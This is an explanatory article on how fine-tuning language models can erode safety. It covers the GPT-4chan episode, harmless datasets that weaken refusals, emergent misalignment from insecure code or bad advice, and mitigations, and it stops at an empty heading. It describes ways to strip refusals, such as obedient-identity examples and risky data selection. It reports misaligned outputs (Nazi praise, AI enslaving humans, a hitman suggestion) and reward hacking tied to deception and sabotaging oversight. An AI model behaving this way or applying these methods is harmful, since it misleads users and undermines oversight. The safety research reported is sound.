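# Fine-tuned models whose harm is not obvious, and how to assess them before release

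## Fine-tuning, and why harm can be hard to see

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset, to change the model's behaviour or add a skill. A company that wants a chatbot to answer insurance questions in its house style takes someone else's model (the starting model), collects a few hundred or a few thousand example conversations, and continues the training on those, because building a language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars. Most fine-tuned models are ordinary tools. Some are plainly harmful, because their makers trained them on hateful or criminal material, and anyone who tries them notices within minutes. The cases in between are harder to judge. The training data may look harmless, the usual tests may find no problems, or the model may do exactly what its maker intended and still be easy to abuse.

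### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, which determine how probable the model makes each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights so that the text in the training data becomes more probable. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on a chosen set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it down for a chatbot as follows. Each example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions from whoever operates the chatbot), a user's message uᵢ, and the answer aᵢ that the trainer wants. With θ for the weights of the starting model, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

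Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In words, fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible, given the messages before them. The formula includes only the training examples. The model's responses to all other messages are a side effect that nobody specifies in advance, and this causes much of the trouble in the hard cases.

Fine-tuning need not change every weight. An adapter is a small file of added weights that changes a model's behaviour, and people can share it without sharing the model. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large table of the model's weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the model computes with W + BA. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers; a correction of rank 16 needs two tables with 4,096 × 16 numbers each,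 about 131,000 in all, or less than one per cent. Hobbyists can train an adapter on a single graphics card. An adapter works only when loaded on top of the starting model, so an assessor has to test the two together.

### Refusals, and who can train them away

A model trained only on general text continues whatever text it receives, including a request for burglary instructions. Chatbot developers therefore add safety training. They train the model on example requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning). They also have people compare or rate the model's answers, then train it towards the ones people preferred (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Among other things, this training teaches the model to decline requests it classifies as harmful, which is called refusal.

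Safety training is a form of fine-tuning. Its effects are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so later training can change them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a firm that fine-tunes a well-behaved model into a study aid for high-school students. The firm relies on the original model's refusals, takes no further precautions, and may end up with a chatbot that produces harmful content unrelated to its lessons.

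Who can notice harm in a fine-tuned model depends on how the developer distributes the original. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family. People tune these models on their own or rented machines, so the original developer sees neither the data nor the result and cannot recall the model. A fine-tuning service instead lets customers tune a model they cannot download. The customer uploads a dataset, the company runs the training, and the customer gets access to the tuned model while the weights stay on the company's servers. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes over the data. The company running such a service can screen the data, test the result and cut off access later. For open-weight models, the closest equivalent is a model hub,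 a website that hosts models and adapters for download, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. A hub can check a model only if its maker publishes it there.

### The harmful-response rate

Showing that fine-tuning has made a model less safe requires measuring its safety before and after fine-tuning. The most common measure is the harmful-response rate, which is the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that a model answers with harmful content. If a model gives harmful answers to 33 of 330 prompts, the rate is 10%.

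HEx-PHI, a widely used set of 330 prompts, was built by Qi and colleagues for their 2023 experiments. They sorted the uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit into 11 categories, including malware, fraud, physical harm, privacy violations and political campaigning. For each category they gathered 30 prompts, some from earlier collections of attacks on chatbots and some written by language models.

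The measurement has two steps. The tester first gives the model every prompt, with the randomness in its answers switched off. A second model, GPT-4 in the original work, then receives the prompt, the answer, the relevant policy and a scoring guide, and scores the answer from 1 (the tested model declined) to 5 (it did everything the user asked for). Qi and colleagues report the percentage of answers that score 5. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model.

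Using a language model as judge is worthwhile because simpler methods miss too many harmful answers. If a model gives working instructions for attacking a website and then adds that such attacks are illegal, a search for stock refusal phrases counts the answer as a refusal. Toxicity filters do much worse. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3% of the answers that produced the 91.8% figure, since a competent plan for a fraud need not contain any rude words. Qi and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings with their own on 400 answers. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for the exact score and 0.79 for whether an answer was harmful. That is good enough to tell a harmful-answer rate of 2% from one of 90%, but I would not rely on it to tell 4% from 6%.

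The rate has other weaknesses. In these experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored anywhere from 0% to 5.5% before any fine-tuning, depending on the system prompt, so rates are comparable only when the system prompt is the same. Qi and colleagues also deliberately left out tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, all of which OpenAI's policy restricted, because the models already complied with most such requests before any tuning. Finally, the prompts are fixed, so a low rate is evidence only about those prompts as worded. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a model that refused nearly all of them as written but answered most of them when a few extra words followed them.

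### GPT-4chan, the obvious case

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, published a video about what he called the worst AI ever. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are routine. According to EleutherAI's documentation, *GPT-J 6B*, the model had learned to predict the next token of a large text collection; it had no trained refusals for Kilcher to remove. According to Kilcher's own documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, he trained it for one pass over a dataset published by other researchers, which covered three and a half years of the board from 2016 to 2019. The dataset held 134.5 million posts, as Mellor (2022) reported for Fortune in *'This breaches every principle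 of human research ethics'*.

Kilcher then used the model to post on /pol/, the board it had been trained on. He began with one bot and added nine more. Over two 24-hour periods, the ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts, roughly a tenth of everything on /pol/ in that time by Mellor's account. Users noticed the volume before they noticed anything odd in the writing. Some suspected a government agent, others a team. The bots' empty posts eventually gave them away. Many people on /pol/ post a picture without text, and the bots copied the missing text but could not attach a picture. After Kilcher withdrew the bots, users went on accusing each other of being bots.

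He also put the trained model on Hugging Face for anyone to download, and released a website for trying it and code for running it on a server. He did not release the code for the bots.

Critics distinguished between making the model and what Kilcher did with it. In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer wrote that she could see the point of training and testing such a model, but not of letting it make 30,000 unfiltered posts, and she held Kilcher responsible for those posts. She had tried the demo on four harmless tweets, and three of the replies went badly wrong. One consisted of a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a physician and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, argued in the same thread that no ethics board would have allowed the experiment, because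 it exposed people, many of them teenagers, to harmful content without their knowledge or consent. She wanted access to the model to work as it does for sensitive medical data, where applicants register, describe their research and sign an agreement.

Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a database of swear words did not. He added that he had not released the bot code, and that logins on most websites would stop anyone from posting the way he had. His question is an early form of what people now call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with available models and tools. In the fullest account of the affair, published in The Gradient (2022), Andrey Kurenkov answered that the lack of a documented victim a few days after release proves very little. He also argued that although a determined person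 could have built the same thing from GPT-J, Kilcher had done the first several steps for them. The second answer is better because it identifies something the release added, but nobody on either side measured how much work those steps saved.

The debate then shifted from the model to its creator. On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected to a collective letter against a single independent researcher. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, argued instead that the signatories, mostly from universities and large firms, were appealing to the norms of an "AI community" when the model, the dataset and the hosting were free to anyone, including thousands of hobbyists who had never agreed to any norms.

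GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Kilcher announced that training on 4chan makes a model more truthful, but Kurenkov's explanation is more convincing. In the multiple-choice version, all these models score below chance because they have absorbed the misconceptions that the questions test. Any training that makes a model forget some of them pushes its score up towards chance, and Kurenkov thinks training on random strings would have raised it even more. In the version with written answers, an irrelevant reply counts as truthful as long as it asserts nothing false, which helps a model that tends to change the subject. Vee credits Kilcher with exposing a weak benchmark. A standard safety-related score improved in a model that its own maker called the most horrible on the internet,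 so anyone assessing a fine-tuned model has reason to be cautious about good results.

### What Hugging Face did

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company went through four positions in the weeks that followed.

At first Hugging Face left the model up but disabled the inference widget, which lets visitors try a model in their browser. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, explained in KCramer's thread that he thought the 4chan experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that Kilcher had clearly labelled the model's problems and researchers could learn from it. Other users answered that the widget was never the main danger. Someone who downloads the model can generate hundreds of thousands of posts, while the widget gives a visitor one reply at a time.

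On 7 June Hugging Face gated the model, meaning that only people who met stated conditions could download it. Its engineers had rushed the feature out for this case. Soon afterwards the company blocked downloads altogether. A staff member explained why in *Conditions for availability*, a thread Kilcher had opened to ask what he could do to get the model restored. Hugging Face had weighed open research, the spread of content that directly hurts people, and its wish to work things out with the developer. It first tried to reach an agreement with the developer but ran out of time, and then gave preventing harm priority over open research.

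Later in the month the company made the block indefinite. It accepted that researchers had an interest in the model but wrote that it "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit use to research. It also said it should have asked Kilcher to delay the release. Other downloadable models pose the same problem, because a hub can check users' identities and have them sign a promise but can't see what they do with the file after they download it.

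By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and copies were circulating by torrent and on the Internet Archive, so blocking it on one website did not make it unavailable. Kilcher said he had no connection with the copies, but he added checksums to the model's page so that people could verify them.

Similar models have appeared since. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray announced two newer models on Hugging Face, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, both tuned on 4chan posts and offered as complete models and as separate adapters. The data come mostly from 2023 and leave out /pol/. v2ray says the models are fun to talk to and useful for studying the forum, and asks people to use them only for research and to moderate the output before posting it anywhere. These models are less clear-cut than the original because, although the forum has a bad name, its worst board is excluded.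 The description alone is not enough to settle how harmful they are.

### Where harm hides

During the argument over GPT-4chan, Alberto Romero asked in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, what should happen in "more nuanced cases". GPT-4chan was an extreme case, with a toxic dataset and a toxic result. Romero contrasted it with a carefully designed political disinformation campaign, whose harm is not obvious to observers.

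Suppose a campaign fine-tunes a model on several thousand courteous, well-argued comments about a coming election. A toxicity filter flags none of them. The tuned model still declines to write malware, so its harmful-response rate hardly changes. Someone who samples fifty outputs finds only reasonable opinions. The harm occurs when the campaign posts a hundred thousand such comments under invented names, so reading individual comments doesn't reveal it.

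GPT-4chan's harm, by contrast, was easy to see. The dataset's title named the 4chan board its posts came from, the model produced a slur within four prompts, and Kilcher showed the misuse in a video. Harm is harder to spot when one or more of these signs is missing.

Fine-tuning on a dataset can make a model more harmful even when none of the examples is objectionable. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and the rate of harmful responses rose every time. A reviewer who read every example would have found nothing to remove, because the harm came from how training changed the weights. Flawed data on one narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on subjects the data never cover.

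Ordinary tests can miss harm because they use a limited number of prompts, usually written before the tuned model existed. The model can answer all of them acceptably and still behave badly on questions that nobody thought to connect with its training, or only when a certain phrase appears. Adding more prompts of the same kind does little to reveal this behavior.

**The harm can come from how people use the model.** The data are fine, the outputs are what the maker wanted, and the model passes its tests correctly, but people still do harm with it. Romero's campaign is an example, as are other models tuned to persuade and any model whose skill is as useful to criminals as to its intended users. Inspecting the file cannot establish whether such a model will cause harm, because that depends on who downloads it and what they do with it, which Hugging Face found it could not control.

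## Harmless training data that weakens a model's refusals

A developer can collect harmless data, follow the recommended training procedure, confirm that the model has improved at its task, and still publish a model that is less safe than the one they started with. The training data contain no harmful requests, so they contain no examples of the model refusing one. The developer's tests usually cover only the new task, so nobody notices that the refusals have weakened.

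### The first measurements

The finding comes from 2023 experiments in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on three public datasets of everyday instructions. Alpaca is a Stanford collection of instructions with answers. Dolly, from the software company Databricks, contains 15,000 records of question answering, writing and summarising. LLaVA-Instruct is used to train language models to talk about pictures. The team trained each model on the data once, and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

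| Starting model | Training data | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Openly harmful examples do far more damage. In the same experiments, models trained on them answered 80% or more of harmful requests. But going from answering one harmful request in three hundred to one in six is still a large change, and the people who tuned the chatbot had no reason to suspect it.

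After fine-tuning, both models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, and this held for every dataset examined. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, though they could not rule out a bias in the text the models first learned from. A higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse, while extra passes over the data did not reliably do so.

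### Newer models

Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are old models, and safety training has changed since. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, repeated the Dolly experiment on three newer open-weight models. They trained an adapter for one pass through the data, then tested each model on harmful requests from five HEx-PHI categories. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, on which an answer scores high only if it complies and contains specific, usable content. The average was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they describe as a substantial increase over the same models before tuning.

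Training on mathematics can have the same effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that take speech as input on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found in *SPQR* that harmless fine-tuning can make an image generator produce unsafe pictures again after developers had trained it not to.

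Some newer results are much more reassuring. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three recent models on 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. On a standard set of harmful requests, scored from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), Llama-3.2-3B then averaged 1.04, Llama-3.1-8B 1.13 and Qwen3-4B 1.00. Llama-3.1-8B had averaged 1.01 before fine-tuning, so its score hardly changed, although the same model lost a good deal of its safety in the Dolly experiment.

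The two teams used different data, training settings and tests, and safety scores also vary from run to run, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Ordinary tuning sometimes does serious damage and sometimes almost none, so a developer can't rely on a dataset's good reputation to know that training on it is safe, and has to measure the result. None of these experiments covers a current commercial flagship model.

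### Toxicity in models that people download

Laboratory experiments use a handful of datasets, but in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) also looked at models published by hobbyists and small firms. They measured toxicity, meaning abusive language about groups of people, which overlaps with lost refusals but is not the same.

They began with six small models, two generations each from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They included the version from before instruction tuning where the company had released one. They also trained an adapter on Dolly for each of the six chat versions and added two popular community-made variants of each from Hugging Face, for 28 models in all. Every model continued or answered 2,400 prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from a standard collection, 1,000 rated severely toxic in that collection, and 400 about race,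 age, gender and religion. A classifier labelled each output as toxic or not.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | Company's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

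The Dolly dataset contains no deliberately toxic material, yet one pass of fine-tuning on it undid most of the reduction in toxicity that Meta had achieved with Llama-3.1 and nearly all of the reduction that Google had achieved with Gemma-2. The older Gemma became more toxic than it had been before Google's safety work. Llama-2 was the exception, because its toxicity changed too little to distinguish from chance, but its chat version was also the most toxic before this fine-tuning.

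The community models were harder to predict. A Llama-2 variant tuned to remove refusals produced toxic text 10% of the time. A Gemma-2 variant tuned for the same purpose did so only 0.8% of the time, barely more than Google's own version. Of two Llama-3.1 variants, tuned for Chinese and German respectively, one appeared slightly more toxic than the original and the other slightly less, but neither difference was large enough to be credible.

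Hawkins and colleagues could not see the data used to train the community models, so their results do not explain why these models differ. They also checked only the first 50 tokens of each output, and only for abuse, so the Gemma variant's 0.8% is no evidence that it would refuse to write a phishing email. The study does show that a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to its toxicity. People downloaded the selected models more than 60,000 times in the month before the analysis.

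### Why refusals give way

Refusals can change because fine-tuning fits only the training examples, but this does not explain why they weaken so easily. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

One possible explanation is that refusal depends on the first few words of an answer. Each token a chatbot writes depends on those before it, so if an answer opens with an apology, a refusal follows; if it opens by agreeing, the model tends to carry on and help. Safety training could therefore work by changing little more than the opening, and later training on thousands of answers that begin helping immediately could reverse that change. Orgad and colleagues report that supplying the start of a compliant answer typically disables a model's refusal. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples with no toxic content, in which the model presented itself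 as obedient and opened its answers by agreeing, and its harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. Both results show that openings have great influence, but not that ordinary datasets weaken refusals this way. The ten examples also taught the model a new identity, which may have contributed to the increase.

Refusal may also depend on a small part of the model. Orgad and colleagues cite Wei and others, who traced safety behaviour to under 3% of the weights, and Arditi and others, who found that a single direction in the model's internal activity controlled refusal. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights most responsible for refusing, the model stopped refusing but could still write harmful answers. If so little of the model carries the behaviour, training for an unrelated purpose can disrupt it by accident. However, Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that looked for a cleanly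 separable safety component in the weights and did not find one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model's weights moved as harmless training data made it less safe. They first trained a model on harmful material and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. Pushing the weights further in that direction made the model steadily less safe. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and found that its weights drifted the same way throughout. The model's safety score, which comes from a separate model that rates answers, fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of that drop came late, after the weights had already moved a long way and the score had slipped only to 4. A developer who tests safety halfway through training could therefore be falsely reassured.

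In a related account, recognising a harmful request and declining it are separate steps. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that tuning on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that routes such requests to a refusal. The audio experiments fit this account well, because tuning suppressed those models' refusals but not their detection of harm.

Another explanation starts from the data. Some harmless examples may change the weights in much the same way as harmful ones. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested this by comparing the effect of each example on the model. Let z be a harmless training example, z′ a harmful one, and ℓ the loss, which is high when the model finds the given answer improbable. If one small training step on z, of size η, moves the weights from θ to θ′, then

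ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

The left side is how much more probable the harmful answer becomes after training on the harmless example. The right side can be calculated without training, and it is large when the two examples would change the weights in similar directions. He and colleagues scored each example by its similarity to harmful answers minus its similarity to safe answers to the same requests. They got the clearest signal from the first ten tokens of each answer, which somewhat supports the idea that openings matter. They also tried a simpler comparison, based on the model's internal state at the end of an answer.

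Before tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a fully harmful answer to none of 520 harmful requests. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples it did so for 13.0%. After training on 100 examples whose internal state most resembled that of harmful ones, the figure was 71.0%, slightly more than the 65.8% that followed training on 100 openly harmful examples. With Dolly, random examples gave 8.2% and the best selection 53.3%, though that last figure varied widely between runs. The 100 Alpaca examples that scored as safest gave only 3.8%. Many of the risky examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics. (Others have since extended this work to scoring every example in a dataset for risk.)

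The effect seems weaker in newer models. When Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 Alpaca examples selected in He and colleagues' work, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.59 out of 5 on the same harmful requests as before, and the two other models scored 1.20 and 1.04. The selected examples still did more harm than ordinary data, but far less than they did to Llama-2.

*Safety Offset Learning*, published in October 2026, proposes that training a chatbot to answer harmless questions it used to decline may teach it to refuse less in general, including when it should refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that this does happen under certain conditions. The three models they trained on data built to test the idea averaged between 1.9 and 2.8 out of 5 across three sets of harmful requests. An automated content filter flagged none of the training examples. One of the tuned models refused 3.5% of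 200 everyday instructions, compared with 3.0% before training, a difference that users would not have noticed in ordinary work.

This is awkward for developers, because reducing needless refusals is a common and reasonable goal. Not every attempt to do so is dangerous, though, and other datasets that the team built on the same idea weakened the models less. Replacing refusals also doesn't explain all the damage. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B declined only 2 of the 100 Alpaca examples mentioned above, so training on them had almost no refusals to replace, yet the model still became somewhat less safe.

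### What reduces the damage

The simplest protection is to add examples of harmful requests with refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. The model's harmful-response rate was 5.5% before tuning and 31.8% after tuning without safety examples. With safety examples, the rate after tuning was 21.8% for 250 examples, 19.7% for 500, and 22.1% for 1,000. The first few hundred examples helped, but using more than 500 did not lower the rate further, and the model still gave harmful answers several times as often as before tuning. The team did not measure whether the added examples made the model worse at its task.

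Regularisation limits how far the tuned model can move from the original. The trainer adds a penalty that grows as the two models' predictions diverge. A strong penalty protects the refusals but can also stop the model from learning its new task. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, try to avoid this trade-off by adjusting the penalty during training. They minimise

L = (1 − β) · L_task + β · L_KL

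where L_task is the usual training loss, L_KL measures the divergence from the original model, and β rises when a separate safety check rates the current examples as risky. The check is either a small classifier that reads the model's internal state or a second language model that judges its answers.

Goel and colleagues trained five models on purely harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to about 97% of test requests. The rate fell to between 4% and 14% with a fixed penalty, and to between 2% and 9% with an adjustable penalty. They also report competitive results on Alpaca and GSM8K, so the loss in task performance appears modest.

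Those figures are for data that a safety check can recognise as harmful, whereas the developer here has harmless data. On harmless examples that train the model to be obedient, the results were mixed. The adjustable penalty cut the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 19.7% to 0.8%, but for Qwen2.5-7B only from 22.8% to 16.0%, compared with 3.4% for the untuned model. The penalty is weak here by design, because it loosens when the data look safe, as harmless data do. A fixed penalty avoids this problem, but at a greater risk of limiting how well the model learns the task. *RefusalGuard* instead tries to preserve the internal structure that supports refusals. It reports much better safety after training on GSM8K than with a plain adapter, and competitive accuracy on the maths.

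Orgad and colleagues pruned, or set to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, choosing ones that help it write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary work. After they then trained the models on Dolly, the average harmfulness score was 0.04 with pruning and 0.30 without it for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.08 and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.15 and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B. The benefit was smallest in the largest model, so the method may help less in even bigger ones.

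The pruned models mostly kept their general abilities. The largest loss was in following instructions, and the models also refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about personal finance, which could be a serious problem for an insurance or banking chatbot. Training on a few harmful examples largely restored the ability to write harmful answers, so pruning an open-weight model protects much better against accidents than against people who want to undo it. Orgad and colleagues present the work as a way to understand models, not as a defence ready for use.

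A developer can also use the recommended learning rate and batch size, which takes only some extra time. None of these methods reliably restores a model's original level of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data, so the developer still has to test the finished model.

### If the model knows nothing dangerous

One possible objection is that weakened refusals matter little, because a refusal only withholds what a model could otherwise provide. A small chatbot with no knowledge of dangerous chemistry cannot teach it to anyone, even if it never refuses. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Qi and several co-authors, lends this some support. It says that tuning a model on a few harmful examples seems to expose undesirable behaviour that was already there instead of adding anything new. If so, the harm from lost refusals is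 limited by what the starting model could already do.

For the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the objection is largely right about small models, and losing a refusal changes little. But many harms don't require specialist knowledge. Any fluent chatbot can write a convincing message from a fake bank, a stream of racist abuse or a thousand invented political comments. Fraud and political campaigning were among the subjects on which harmless tuning weakened refusals most. The StrongREJECT scores also suggest that some of the answers were usable, because answers without usable content score low and the tuned models still averaged between 0.20 and 0.30.

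The objection also assumes that users are looking for dangerous information, but many people who use a fine-tuned chatbot are not. A teenager using a study aid may ask about self-harm or extreme dieting, and the danger is that the model will go along with the request, even if every fact in the answer can be found with a web search.

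## Narrow training data that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning on flawed data about a single subject can make a model give malicious answers to innocent questions about subjects the data don't cover, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Misalignment here means behaviour at odds with what a model's developers and users want, such as deceiving people or urging them to break the law. A model with weakened refusals, by contrast, does harm when somebody asks it for something harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025 and published an extended account in Nature in January 2026.

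### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contains a security hole. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to alter the copy. The requests never mention security, and the answers contain only code, with no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, while the original rarely did.

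The team then asked the tuned model eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming. In some, the user is bored, wants to make money fast or has had enough of their husband. In another, the model has to say what it would do as ruler of the world. Because answers vary between attempts, the team collected many for each question. A GPT-4o judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge removed the incoherent ones. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans, and one advised the unhappy spouse to consider hiring a hitman.

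Rates of misaligned answers differ widely between models. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave almost none. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) names Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the other model most affected in the original experiments, but its rate on the ordinary questions was only a few per cent. Betley and colleagues cite work by Turner and others on open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which found that the rate rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma.

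The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so the harmful-response rate could look acceptable for a model that recommends murder to a user with marital problems. Models that the team had deliberately tuned to stop refusing did the opposite, complying with harmful requests but staying civil on the open questions.

### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues varied the training data to find the cause. Models trained on the same requests paired with secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. The researchers also kept the insecure code and changed only the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned either.

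The answers in the two insecure datasets are the same, so a scanner that looks for security holes would flag both equally. Only the requests differ, and they determine whether the assistant appears to be sabotaging a customer who trusts it or helping a teacher who asked for flawed code. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters, as well as the content of its messages. A reviewer who checks only the answers for harmful content may therefore overestimate how much exploits written openly for security students will change a model's general conduct, and underestimate the effect of subtly wrong answers to trusting users.

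A later test weakened this reassuring result for one of the two models tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. They then reworded the questions to resemble the training messages, adding that the user was preparing class materials and that the purpose was legitimate. With the new wording, 7.1% of answers were misaligned on average across seven training runs. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. After the same training and rewording, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, so the original finding more or less holds for that model.

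### Other narrow data

Many kinds of training data besides insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues summarise results from Turner and others, who obtained misalignment rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations for extreme sports. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

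The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, some of which were exaggerated, such as advice never to see a doctor. This is a problem for anyone who screens data by reading it, because a reader without specialist knowledge will miss the subtle errors.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, and the evidence is mixed on whether training models on it causes broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that Taylor and others (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on reward hacking in otherwise harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and saw no broad misalignment, although the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

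Language models wrote most of these datasets on instruction, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary work. Wang and colleagues also trained models on incorrect answers written by people, and found broad misalignment only when the tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company whose training data contain honest mistakes by its own staff probably runs a smaller risk than these experiments suggest, but nobody has measured that risk across many real datasets.

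Models that take images as well as text add a measurement problem. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers to questions about the people in them. Any reviewer would have rejected this data, but the results are still useful because the team tested the tuned models on unrelated questions both with and without pictures. A judge scored three answers to each question from 0 to 100, and the team kept the worst score. The scores measure severity, so they can't be compared with the percentages above.

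| Size of adapter | Text-only questions | Questions with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 1.2 | 39.1 |
| Rank 128 | 41.2 | 70.7 |

The original model scored about 1.4 on the questions with pictures. An assessor who tested the rank-8 adapter with text alone would have concluded that the training had no effect. Gulati and Raval also report that training on data that is only 10% harmful is enough to produce a score of 39.1. They give the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with wholly harmful data, so one of the two results may be a mistake, and the 10% figure needs confirming.

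### A persona that was already there

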